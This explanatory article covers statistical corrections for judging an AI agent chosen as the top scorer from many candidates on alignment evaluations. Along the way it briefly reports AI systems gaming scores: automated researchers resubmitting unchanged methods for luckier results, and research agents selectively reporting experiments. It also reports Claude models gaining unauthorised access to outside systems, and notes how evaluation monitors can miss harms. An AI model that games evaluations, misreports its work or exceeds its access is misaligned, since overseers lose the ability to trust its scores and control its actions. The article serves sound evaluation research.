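# Multiple-testing corrections for evaluating AI agents chosen from large searches

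## Choosing one agent from many candidates

Multiple-testing corrections are statistical rules for judging a result that someone picked out of many. Statisticians developed most of them in the second half of the twentieth century for experimenters who ran dozens of comparisons and wanted to know which striking results to believe. AI developers now face a similar problem when they score many versions of an agent on an alignment evaluation and release the one that did best. Such an evaluation tests whether a system behaves as its makers intend, for example whether it deceives users or grabs access it does not need. The winning score reflects both how good the agent is and luck in the test, and developers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

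A *candidate* is anything being compared, such as an agent, a model, a prompt, a training method or a trading strategy. A *search* is any process that scores many candidates and keeps the best. People, an optimiser or other AI agents may run it. A *trial* is one scoring of one candidate. Re-runs count as trials, and so do scorings of candidates that were later discarded. The *winner* is the candidate the search keeps because it scored best.

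### Where the candidates come from

Ordinary training can produce many candidates to choose from. A number called a seed fixes the random choices that training begins from, so running one recipe from five seeds gives five somewhat different models. Saving copies during training ("checkpoints" or "snapshots") gives many more. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, report that teams usually choose among these models after a single pass over a limited set of test items, because each extra scoring means paying to generate long answers and then checking them.

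People disagree about whether the big developers choose models this way on alignment tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes running capability evaluations on several snapshots during training, then judging risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it, which differs from keeping the top scorer. But in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous AI commentator nostalgebraist objected to an earlier Anthropic card, arguing that if a company tests successive snapshots and releases one when enough tests pass, the released model is guaranteed to have passed, so passing is poor evidence of alignment. One of the card's co-authors replied that the assessment had mostly consisted of adaptive attempts to provoke bad behaviour, with little iteration against it, though the same worry would apply to a team that iterated until its best attempts to provoke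 such behaviour stopped working. In its April 2026 risk assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that frequent iteration against evaluations can overfit them. It rates this risk as low for that model, partly because it holds back its audits and deployment monitoring as a final test.

Prompts are easier to vary than models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study programs that write many candidate instructions for one fixed model, try them on example questions, refine the promising ones and return a single prompt. They distinguish which prompt looked best on those examples from how well the returned prompt will do, on average, on new questions. The two coincide unless there has been a search, and only performance on new questions matters to anyone deploying the system.

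Developers also vary the agent's design, meaning the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The attempts of a whole field can together amount to one search. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found 173 competing models and agent designs in a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. Those entries are visible, but developers can also test candidates privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents Meta doing this on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Meta tested 27 private variants there in a single month, just before it released its Llama 4 models, plus 16 more on the site's vision leaderboard, and it was not required to publish the ones it dropped.

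AI agents now run searches themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents proposed training methods to reduce a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small model. The model was trained with each method for about half an hour and then scored, and the agents could see the leaderboard before proposing the next method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner call the best method's score "biased upwards" because it was the best of roughly 150. This is the closest published case to the situation above, since the best method was chosen from a large search by its score on alignment benchmarks.

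### What a score measures

An agent acts by following a *policy*, a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each possible action. In a language-model agent, the policy depends on the trained weights, the prompt and the surrounding software, so a new prompt makes a new candidate. Nobody can yet tell whether a large model's policy is good by inspecting the model, so an evaluator runs the agent on a sample of tasks, marks each attempt and averages the marks to get the *evaluation score*. The agent's true value is the average it would get over the whole population of tasks from which the sample came.

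The *standard error* measures how far a score typically lands from the true value because of the particular sample. For an average over *n* independent tasks, it is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √*n*, or √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for pass-or-fail marks with pass rate *p*. The two leaders in the SWE-bench snapshot of Xu and colleagues tied at 79.2 percent on 500 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. During 2025 the top score on that benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Comparing two entries on the same tasks cancels some of the noise, since hard tasks are hard for both. But even if two entries disagree on only 5 percent of the tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about one point.

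To decide whether a candidate beats some standard (the agent already in use, or a stock-market index), statisticians start from the *null hypothesis* that it does not. The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A significant result for a candidate that does not beat the standard is a *false positive*. People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3 percent chance that the candidate is no better than the standard. The actual chance can be much higher when most of the candidates in the search are no better than the standard.

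### One hundred worthless funds

Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, give the standard illustration. Suppose 100 mutual funds, none of which can beat the market, are each tested at the 5 percent level. Each fund has a 5 percent chance of looking skilled by luck, so on average five of them will. Each test is valid on its own, and the error comes from showing an investor those five funds without the other 95.

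On average, five of the 100 unskilled funds will look skilled, even if their returns are correlated. If the funds are independent, the chance that at least one looks skilled is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. Finding a fund that beats the market at the 5 percent level in such a search is therefore almost no evidence of skill.

That 99.4 percent is a *family-wise error rate*, the probability of one or more false positives across a family of tests. Bonferroni's rule is the simplest way to limit it. With *m* tests and a tolerated error rate α, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most α/*m*. For 100 funds and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. The rule works because each worthless candidate has at most an α/*m* chance of passing, and the chance that any of them passes is at most the sum of those chances. There are at most *m* worthless candidates, so the sum is at most α, even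 when the tests are not independent.

The correction can make a seemingly strong result insignificant. Foster and colleagues tested Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, and got a p-value of about 0.00095. But they had chosen it because of its famous record. If it is the best of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 0.00095 × 500 = 0.475, which is no evidence of skill.

Holm's rule gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and sometimes finds more significant results. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), the one after with α/(*m* − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. All the p-values before that one count as significant.

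Some researchers can accept a few false positives as long as most of their findings are true. They can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant (counted as zero when there are none). The Benjamini-Hochberg rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, and declares all results up to that rank significant. It keeps the false discovery rate at or below α when the tests are independent, and under some kinds of positive correlation.

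### A worked example with six candidates

Suppose a developer's current agent has a true score of 80 out of 100 on an honesty evaluation. The developer trains six candidate replacements and scores each with a standard error of 2 points. Candidate A scores 85.0, which is 2.5 standard errors above 80, and the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.0062. The p-values in the other rows are calculated the same way, and α is 0.05 throughout.

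| Candidate | Score | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0 | 0.0062 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 84.7 | 0.0094 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 84.0 | 0.0228 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 83.4 | 0.0446 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 81.0 | 0.3085 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 79.0 | 0.6915 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

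Four candidates look better than the current agent without any correction. Only A still does after the Bonferroni correction, A and B do after Holm's, and A, B and C do after Benjamini-Hochberg.

If the developer will release only one agent, the family-wise error rate is the one to control. The false discovery rate suits a laboratory that sends forty promising methods on for further study and can tolerate two false positives among them. It averages errors over a list, and a developer with one release has no such list. If A had scored 84.7, the same as B, it would have missed the Bonferroni threshold and also Holm's, which is identical for the top candidate. Benjamini-Hochberg would still have accepted A because C's result was strong enough for the procedure to accept all three, which is reasonable when building a list but makes little sense as a reason to release A.

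When no candidate is any good, every discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Foster and colleagues think markets are close to this case, because traders would quickly exploit any lasting advantage. They therefore care mainly about whether anything beats the market, and less about how many things do. Alignment training is probably further from this case, since some methods clearly do change behaviour.

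All three rules need an accurate *m*, which is often the hardest part to get. Re-runs count toward it. When Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by their automated researchers, they excluded 2.4 percent for cheating, and one of the main kinds was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Selection can also be hidden from readers. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up, and found that both chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data. An automated auditor that saw only the finished papers detected methodological flaws with 51 percent accuracy, which is about chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74 percent.

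Correlation between candidates is another complication for *m*. Chen and Li point out that models trained from a shared base often succeed and fail on the same items. A hundred near-copies therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a high score by luck. Bonferroni's rule is still valid in this case, but stricter than necessary.

### Why finance met the problem early

In finance, the candidates are trading strategies, and the usual trial is a *backtest*, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past market data. The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the strategy's average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as a Treasury bill pays) divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that earns 6 percent a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 12 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Over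 ten years of roughly independent, normally distributed returns, a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 0.32. About 5 percent of worthless strategies would therefore score 0.52 or better over a decade, and their results would be hard to tell from those of the strategy with a ratio of 0.5.

An analyst can backtest thousands of trading strategies in an afternoon, but all of them are tested on the same market history. A *fresh test*, on data that played no part in choosing the winner, requires waiting years for new market data to accumulate. Fund managers also gain from showing investors a good record, and investors lose money when that record was luck. Machine-learning researchers had less reason to worry about lucky winners because they could often collect new test questions. That is harder when an alignment evaluation took a team months to build or requires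 observing an agent for weeks. Still, very little published work applies finance's corrections to alignment evaluations, and much of the case for doing so is an argument by analogy.

Anyone deciding about a winner needs to know how far to discount its score. Candidate A passed the strictest rule in the table, so the developer has fair grounds for believing that it beats the current agent. But A's true score may be lower than 85, because the developer looked at A for coming top, and candidates that come top have, on average, had good luck. Statisticians call the average amount by which winners' measured scores exceed their true scores the *winner's curse*, and a significance test does not remove it.

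The other is how to notice harms that never appear in the *evaluation window*, the episodes and length of time over which anyone observes the agent before deciding. Investors face the same problem with strategies that earn steadily until one huge loss. Adjusting for the number of trials cannot help if the harm occurred in none of them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests had found three of them, and the fourth was in transcripts the scan had missed. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the scanned transcripts at random would have had about a 98 percent chance of missing all three.

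## Why the best score of many is too high

Suppose a developer trains 150 agents that all have a true pass rate of 90 percent on an honesty evaluation, and scores each one on its own sample of 400 scenarios. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Most of the scores will land between 87 and 93 percent, but the best will be about 94 percent on average. If the developer releases the agent with the best score, it will still pass only 90 percent of the time.

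An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this. For a score of 94 percent on 400 scenarios, the usual 95 percent interval runs from 91.7 to 96.3 percent, which excludes the true value. The interval would be valid if the developer had picked the agent before seeing any scores, but the developer picked it after seeing all 150.

### The expected maximum

To find the size of the effect, write each score as the common true value plus σZ, where σ is the standard error and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The largest of *N* draws falls below a level *x* only if all of them do. For independent draws, the probability of that is Φ(*x*)ᴺ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. The average of the largest draw is then an integral that has no simple formula, but a good approximation exists:

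E[max] ≈ (1 − *g*) *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *g* *z*(1 − 1/(*Ne*))

Here *z*(*p*) is the normal quantile (the value that a fraction *p* of draws fall below), *g* is Euler's constant (0.577), and *e* is 2.718.

The approximation comes from counting how many draws exceed a high level. On average, one draw in *N* exceeds *z*(1 − 1/*N*), and 1/*e* of a draw exceeds *z*(1 − 1/(*Ne*)). Let *a* be the distance between these two levels. Each further step of *a* cuts the average count by roughly another factor of *e*, so at *t* steps above the first level the average count is about *e*⁻ᵗ. If rare, independent events occur *c* times on average, the chance of seeing none is about *e*⁻ᶜ. The largest draw therefore lies less than *t* steps above the first level with probability exp(−*e*⁻ᵗ). This is the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is Euler's constant, *g*. So the expected maximum is the first level plus *g*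 × *a*, which rearranges into the formula above.

| Candidates (*N*) | Approximate expected maximum | Exact value | Inflation with a standard error of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.51 | 3.8 points |
| 150 | 2.67 | 2.65 | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 3.85 | 5.8 points |

For the 150 agents, the winner's curse is 2.65 × 1.5, or 4.0 points. The bell curve slightly overstates it because pass rates have less room above 90 percent than below. The exact expected best score is about 93.8. Some writers approximate the multiplier as √(2 ln *N*), which is much too high for small searches. For four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

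The inflation grows slowly with the size of the search, rising by about half when the number of candidates goes from 100 to 10,000. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes four times as many scenarios.

### Candidates of different quality

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the winner's curse smaller, because a candidate that is clearly better than the rest needs less luck to win. Decision analysts call the winner's curse the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculate its average size for three alternatives whose estimates each have a standard error of 1. The winner's estimate is on average 0.85 too high when the three are equally good, 0.54 too high when their true values are one standard error apart, and 0.21 too high when they are two standard errors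 apart. The 2006 paper understated the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in a simulation.

Bayesian statistics gives a way to calculate how much of a high score to believe. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and each score adds independent noise with standard error σ. A candidate that scores *s* then has an expected true value of

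*m* + *h*(*s* − *m*), where *h* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The fraction *h* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Statisticians call the correction *shrinkage* because it pulls each score toward the mean. If the assumed distribution of true values is right, the same formula holds for the winner as for everyone else, because once a candidate's score is known, learning that it came top doesn't change the estimate of its true value.

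The winner's curse under these assumptions is (1 − *h*) × √(τ² + σ²) × the expected maximum from the table. Suppose the true pass rates of the 150 agents have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around 90 percent, the same size as the noise. Then *h* is 0.5, and the best score will be about 95.6 percent on average. The agent with that score will have a true pass rate of about 92.8 percent, which is 2.8 points above the average for all the agents and 2.8 points below its score.

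Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four new versions, and the search kept the best if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. They also scored the versions on 600 other questions to see how good they really were. When the small set had 16 questions, the winners' measured lead over the average of their round was 5.0 points too large. Shrinkage reduced this error to within 0.6 points on average, although a single run gave only a rough estimate of *h*.

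Hu and Tang also point out that a search with only one candidate can overstate a gain if it keeps the candidate only when it scores higher than the current version. Suppose a change makes an agent worse by one standard error. It will pass the comparison 16 percent of the time, and when it does, its measured effect will be on average 1.53 standard errors too high.

The weak point of shrinkage is the assumed distribution of true values, or *prior*, which researchers usually estimate from the scores. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, warn that this estimate is noisy when there are few candidates. The method can also shrink scores too much when one candidate really is far better than the others. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so that the result depends less on the choice of prior.

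### The effective number of trials

The table assumes independent scores, but the scores of agents trained from a shared base are not independent. Developers usually test all the agents on the same scenarios, so an unusually easy set raises every score. This shared error does not affect which agent scores highest. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent scores.

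With ρ = 0.75, the inflation for the 150 equal agents drops from 4.0 points to 2.0, about what seven independent agents would produce. With ρ = 0.9, it drops to 1.3 points, about what three would produce. The *effective number of trials* is the number of independent trials that would give the same inflation, so here it is about seven or three rather than 150. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio, used in finance, builds on the same expected-maximum formula and also uses this number.

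The shared luck still matters to anyone who wants to know the winner's pass rate. It averages out over many possible tests, but on the one test the developer ran, it may have made all 150 scores a point too high, and no correction for the number of trials can remove that error.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured redundancy among prompts for three text-classification tasks and two small language models. It estimated, by two methods, that pools of 105 to 111 prompts were equivalent to only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Prompts written by a language model were the most redundant, supplying 0.02 to 0.04 independent draws each, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Correcting for the raw number of prompts lowered the winner's score so much that the uncorrected score was more accurate.

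These counts are hard to use as a general conversion rate. The same study found an inflation of 8.8 points when it chose the best of 100 prompts on 100 questions. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the best of four independent and equally good prompts would score at most about 5 points too high. An inflation of 8.8 points would take at least 16 such prompts. The prompts clearly overlap a lot, but the effective number depends heavily on the method used to estimate it.

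Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation on public leaderboards directly, without the count, using a *bootstrap*, a method that imitates new samples by redrawing from the old one. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and find the winner on each draw. They measure how far the winner's score on that draw exceeds its score on all 500 tasks, average this over 5,000 draws and scale the result down to the size of the full benchmark. Redrawing whole tasks preserves the correlation between entries because each drawn task includes every entry's result on it.

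The bootstrap estimates the inflation of the two leaders' scores at 0.9 points. The simple formula, which treats the 173 entries as equal and independent, would give about 4.9 points, so it can greatly overstate the inflation when candidates are unequal and overlap. Even 0.9 points matters on this leaderboard, because seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

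Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking entries on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The method reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They warn that it can overcorrect when the real differences between entries are about as large as the noise.

### What the developer wants to know

Berman and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people often confuse when they discuss the winner's curse. Suppose the winner scores 94 percent but has a true pass rate of 90 percent, while the best agent in the search has a true pass rate of 92 percent. The score overstates the winner's true pass rate by 4 points and the best agent's by 2 points. The developer also loses 2 points by releasing the wrong agent, a loss that decision theorists call *regret*. Regret always equals the difference between the two overstatements.

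A developer who needs to know whether the released agent is safe enough needs the first number, while someone asking how good this training recipe can get needs the second. A developer who will release something regardless, and wants the best agent, should minimise regret. Correcting the winner's score usually doesn't help with that, because subtracting, say, 4 points from every score leaves the same agent on top.

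Shrinkage can change the winner if some candidates were tested on fewer scenarios. Suppose true pass rates again have a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One agent passes 95 percent of 50 scenarios and another passes 94 percent of 400. Shrinkage lowers the first agent's estimated pass rate to about 90.6 percent and the second's to 92 percent, so the second is the better choice.

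### A fresh test

The most reliable way to learn the winner's true pass rate is to test it again on new scenarios. The new score is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, so on average it equals the true pass rate. This method needs no prior, no count of trials and no estimate of correlation. It may also require few extra runs. The search over 150 agents took 60,000 scored runs, and testing the winner on 400 new scenarios adds less than 1 percent to that.

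A fresh test can still be too small to give a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points. A test also stops being fresh if the developer dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same scenarios, because the second try extends the search.

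When new scenarios are scarce, the developer can split the existing ones, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. Choosing on fewer scenarios makes a wrong choice more likely. Suppose two agents' true pass rates differ by 2 points. If each is scored on its own 400 scenarios, the worse one wins about 17 percent of the time, and the expected regret is 0.35 points. With 200 scenarios each, it wins about 25 percent of the time, and the expected regret is 0.50 points. *MUSE* (Xu, Qian and Gao, 2025) treats dividing a fixed testing budget as a trade-off between choosing well, which requires testing all the contenders about equally, and measuring the winner well, which requires testing whichever one looks best more than the others. Its design gives extra weight to choosing well when the contenders are far apart, because a wrong choice then loses more performance.

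Another option is *cross-fitting*, in which the developer splits the data in half, uses each half to choose an agent, scores that agent on the other half and averages the two scores. This uses all the data for both choosing and scoring. But the two choices may differ, and then the average combines the scores of two agents when the developer can release only one.

### Inference conditional on having won

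Berman and colleagues describe and test a method by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey that needs no new data and no prior. The winner must have scored higher than the runner-up, so if the runner-up scored 93.5 percent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below 93.5 percent cut off. The method estimates the winner's true pass rate as the value that would make the observed score the median of this cut-off distribution.

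A narrow win is weak evidence of quality because luck could easily have decided it, so the correction is larger when the runner-up is close. Suppose two independent scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the winner has 94 percent. The corrected estimate of the winner's score is 93.8 percent if the runner-up has 92, but about 91.3 percent if the runner-up has 93.5.

The method becomes unreliable when the top two scores are very close. With the runner-up at 93.9, the same calculation gives an estimate of about 78 percent, which 400 scenarios are not enough to justify. Close scores can also make confidence intervals infinitely long. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose a hybrid method. It first builds a band around each candidate's score, wide enough that all the true values are very likely to fall within their bands at once, then applies the conditional method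 only within the winner's band. With 150 independent candidates and the settings that Berman and colleagues use, the winner's band extends about 6.2 points on either side of its score, so the estimate cannot fall below about 88 percent.

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments and found that none was best overall. Cross-fitting removed the most bias when the candidates were about equally good. When one was clearly better, the uncorrected score did best, because there was little bias to remove and the corrections added noise. Choosing by the uncorrected scores on all the data also gave the lowest regret. In simulations based on a commercial website-testing platform, where most changes had no effect, shrinkage gave the smallest squared errors. Their largest experiments had ten candidates, so these rankings may not hold for a search over 150 agents.

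### Errors that a second sample repeats

All of these corrections deal with chance. A score can also be too high because the scoring method is wrong, and an optimiser tends to find the candidates that the method overrates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting the data does not solve this problem.

Some policies choose an action for each person, such as which city a resettlement agency should send a refugee to. Nobody can observe whether a refugee would have found work in a different city, so researchers often train a model on past placements, use it to choose better ones, and use it again to predict how many more refugees will find jobs. A careful researcher trains a second model on separate data for the prediction. This makes the chance errors of the two models independent, but the models can still share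 systematic errors. The predicted benefit is then wrong by the second model's average error over the placements the policy chooses. Those are the placements the first model rated highly, so if both models overrate the same ones, the prediction is too optimistic.

In one of their examples, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at 99 percent of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to data from past patients. Very few of them received doses above 99 percent of the maximum, so the line fits almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.003. The analyst chooses the maximum dose because the line predicts the highest benefit there, 0.995, but the actual benefit is zero. Fitting a second sample of any size gives the same line.

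A more flexible model may not help, because analysts usually *regularise* such models, penalising large or complicated effects to keep the model from fitting noise. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to one city, and educated refugees were more likely to find work in every city. The data can hardly show whether education helps in general or only in that city, and the penalty makes the model attribute part of the benefit to each explanation. The model then predicts a gain from matching refugees to cities by education, when there is none. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model can represent the truth, predicts past outcomes accurately and gives stable results on new samples.

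They also simulated a resettlement programme with 43 cities in which no policy could improve on random placement. Model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60 percent, while published studies of real programmes had reported 22 to 75 percent. The published policies may work, but this method would have produced large estimates even if they didn't. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefit of an optimised policy from past data, 53 used a model in this way. An unbiased alternative counts only the people whose actual placement matched the policy's choice, and gives more weight to rare placements. With 43 cities there are few matches, so its estimates were too noisy to show whether a policy improved on random placement.

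An evaluator who runs an agent on new scenarios and marks its actions correctly avoids the problem because there are no unobserved outcomes to fill in. But evaluators often use another language model as the judge. If that judge marks confident, evasive answers as honest, a search over 150 agents may select the most confidently evasive agent, and the same judge would pass it again on fresh scenarios. Bastani and colleagues did not study AI judges, but the analogy suggests that a fresh test should also use a different way of marking, such as human review of a sample of transcripts.

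### When more searching yields nothing

When scoring errors are normally distributed, a larger search finds a better candidate on average, even though the winner's score exaggerates how much better. A larger search can do worse if the errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose one agent in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds between 20 and 1,000 points to its score, regardless of its quality. In a search over ten agents, almost certainly none will trigger the bug, and the top scorer will tend to be a good agent. In a search over 10,000, about ten will trigger it. The winner will be the one with the largest bonus, and on average it will be no better than an agent picked at random.

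Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Let the score be *V* + *X*, where *V* is a candidate's true value and *X* is an independent error, and suppose the search keeps candidates that score at least *t*. The theorem needs three conditions:

- *V* has a finite mean.
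- *X* is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is.
- Very large values of *V* are much rarer than very large values of *X*. Formally, *t*ᵖ Pr(*V* > *t*)/Pr(*X* > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* > 1.

As *t* rises, the average true value of the selected candidates then approaches the average of all candidates, so in the limit selecting by score is no better than choosing at random. This happens because a good candidate with a modest error almost never reaches an extreme score, while a huge error can produce one whatever the candidate's quality.

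A companion theorem covers *light-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare very quickly, as in the normal distribution. With such errors, if *V* has no upper limit and is independent of *X*, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without bound as *t* rises. So the effect of a very large search can depend on errors too rare to appear in a small one.

Sampling noise in a pass rate is light-tailed, and a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the first theorem does not apply directly to the 150 agents. It is more relevant to scores with no natural ceiling, such as those from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, and also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although the results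 for one model on random text were ambiguous.

Light-tailed errors are not enough if their size depends on the candidate's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others are scored exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the extremely high scores come from the middle group. As the search raises its threshold, the average true value of the candidates it keeps therefore approaches a limit no higher than 1.

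## Finance's tests for a strategy picked from many

Bonferroni's rule and the expected-maximum formula use little more than a count of trials and a standard error. A search usually produces more data, such as every strategy's return on every day of the backtest, which show how much the candidates overlap. Econometricians and fund researchers have built several tests that use these data. Almost all the evidence about these tests comes from finance, so the versions for agents described below rest mostly on analogy. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, recommends the same kind of accounting for coding and research agents but tested it only on trading strategies.

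### White's Reality Check

An investor who has searched through many strategies wants to know whether the best one really beats a simple alternative, such as holding the whole market. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, takes as the null hypothesis that no strategy in the search does. The test needs a table with a row for each day and a column for each strategy. Each entry is the strategy's return that day minus the return of the simple alternative, or *benchmark*. The test then has four steps:

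1. Average each column and multiply by √*n*, where *n* is the number of days. Call the largest result *B*.
2. Build an imitation history of *n* days by drawing rows from the table at random, allowing repeats.
3. Average each column of the imitation history, subtract the same column's average in the real history, and multiply by √*n*. Keep the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000. The p-value is the share of these imitation bests that exceed *B*.

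The subtraction in step 3 makes every strategy exactly as good as the benchmark in the imitation histories, so the imitation bests show what luck alone can produce. Without the subtraction, the imitation averages would scatter around the real ones, which include the winner's good luck, and about half or more of the imitation bests would exceed *B*. The null hypothesis also allows strategies that are worse than the benchmark. White assumes that every strategy equals the benchmark because a high best result is then most likely to occur by luck.

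Each draw takes one day's results for all the strategies, so strategies that gain and lose together still do so in the imitation histories. If a search contains 100 copies of one strategy, the best result in each imitation history is the same as for a single copy, and so is the p-value. Bonferroni's rule would multiply the p-value by 100. If the results of 150 strategies have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the best must be about 2.8 standard errors above the benchmark to pass at the 5 percent level, compared with 3.4 under Bonferroni's rule.

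Returns on neighbouring days are often related, since volatile days tend to cluster. White therefore builds each imitation history from runs of consecutive days. After each day, the history continues with the day that came next in the real data with probability 1 − *q*, or jumps to a random day with probability *q*. With *q* = 0.1, the runs last ten days on average.

The test is hard to use in practice mainly because it needs the returns of every strategy in the search, including the discarded ones. White adds that accounting for other researchers' searches of the same market would require their results too.

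### Hansen's test and the Romano-Wolf method

White's test often misses real skill when a search contains many bad or erratic strategies. Step 3 treats a strategy that lost money every year as no worse than a promising one, so adding hopeless strategies raises the imitation bests and the p-value. Very volatile strategies also tend to produce the imitation bests, because the test compares raw averages.

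Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, fixes both problems. It divides each average by its standard error, which puts calm and volatile strategies on the same scale. It also keeps a strategy's poor average in the imitation results, instead of resetting it to the benchmark's, if that average is more than √(2 ln ln *n*) standard errors below the benchmark (about two for 1,250 days). Such a strategy then rarely produces the best imitation result. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) notes that this makes Hansen's test less conservative than White's.

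Both tests check only whether any strategy in the search beats the benchmark. An investor who can hold several strategies would rather know which ones do. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) outlines a stepwise method for this, devised by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf. The method finds the level that only 5 percent of the imitation bests exceed and accepts every strategy above it. It then removes the accepted strategies and recalculates the imitation bests from the rest. With fewer strategies left, the level usually falls, and more may pass. The method stops when a round accepts nothing new. In large samples, the chance of any false positive is at most 5 percent.

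The Romano-Wolf method improves on White's test just as Holm's rule improves on Bonferroni's. A developer who will release only one agent gains nothing from using Romano-Wolf instead of White's test, because the top candidate must clear the same threshold in both.

### The same tests for agents

A developer could apply these tests to agents by replacing days with scenarios and using the current agent as the benchmark. Each entry in the table would be the candidate's score on a scenario minus the current agent's score on it. For harm scores, the developer would reverse the subtraction so that less harm counts as better. Xu and colleagues used a bootstrap that also resamples whole tasks on public leaderboards, which is some evidence that this part of the method works outside finance. However, they used it to estimate the size of the winner's curse, not to calculate a p-value.

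Scenarios written from the same template tend to go right or wrong together, so the developer should draw whole templates. Drawing runs of neighbouring rows is unnecessary because the order of scenarios usually doesn't matter. If 400 scenarios come from 20 templates, they may contain little more information than 20 independent scenarios, and a bootstrap that draws them one at a time would produce p-values that are much too small.

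Rare harms are a more serious problem. An agent that causes harm in one scenario in 1,000 has a 67 percent chance of causing none in a test of 400 scenarios. If it causes none, every bootstrap resample will also contain none, so the bootstrap would show no uncertainty about the agent's harm rate. Also, a small p-value would show only that some candidate is better than the current agent, which may itself be unsafe.

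### How long a backtest must be

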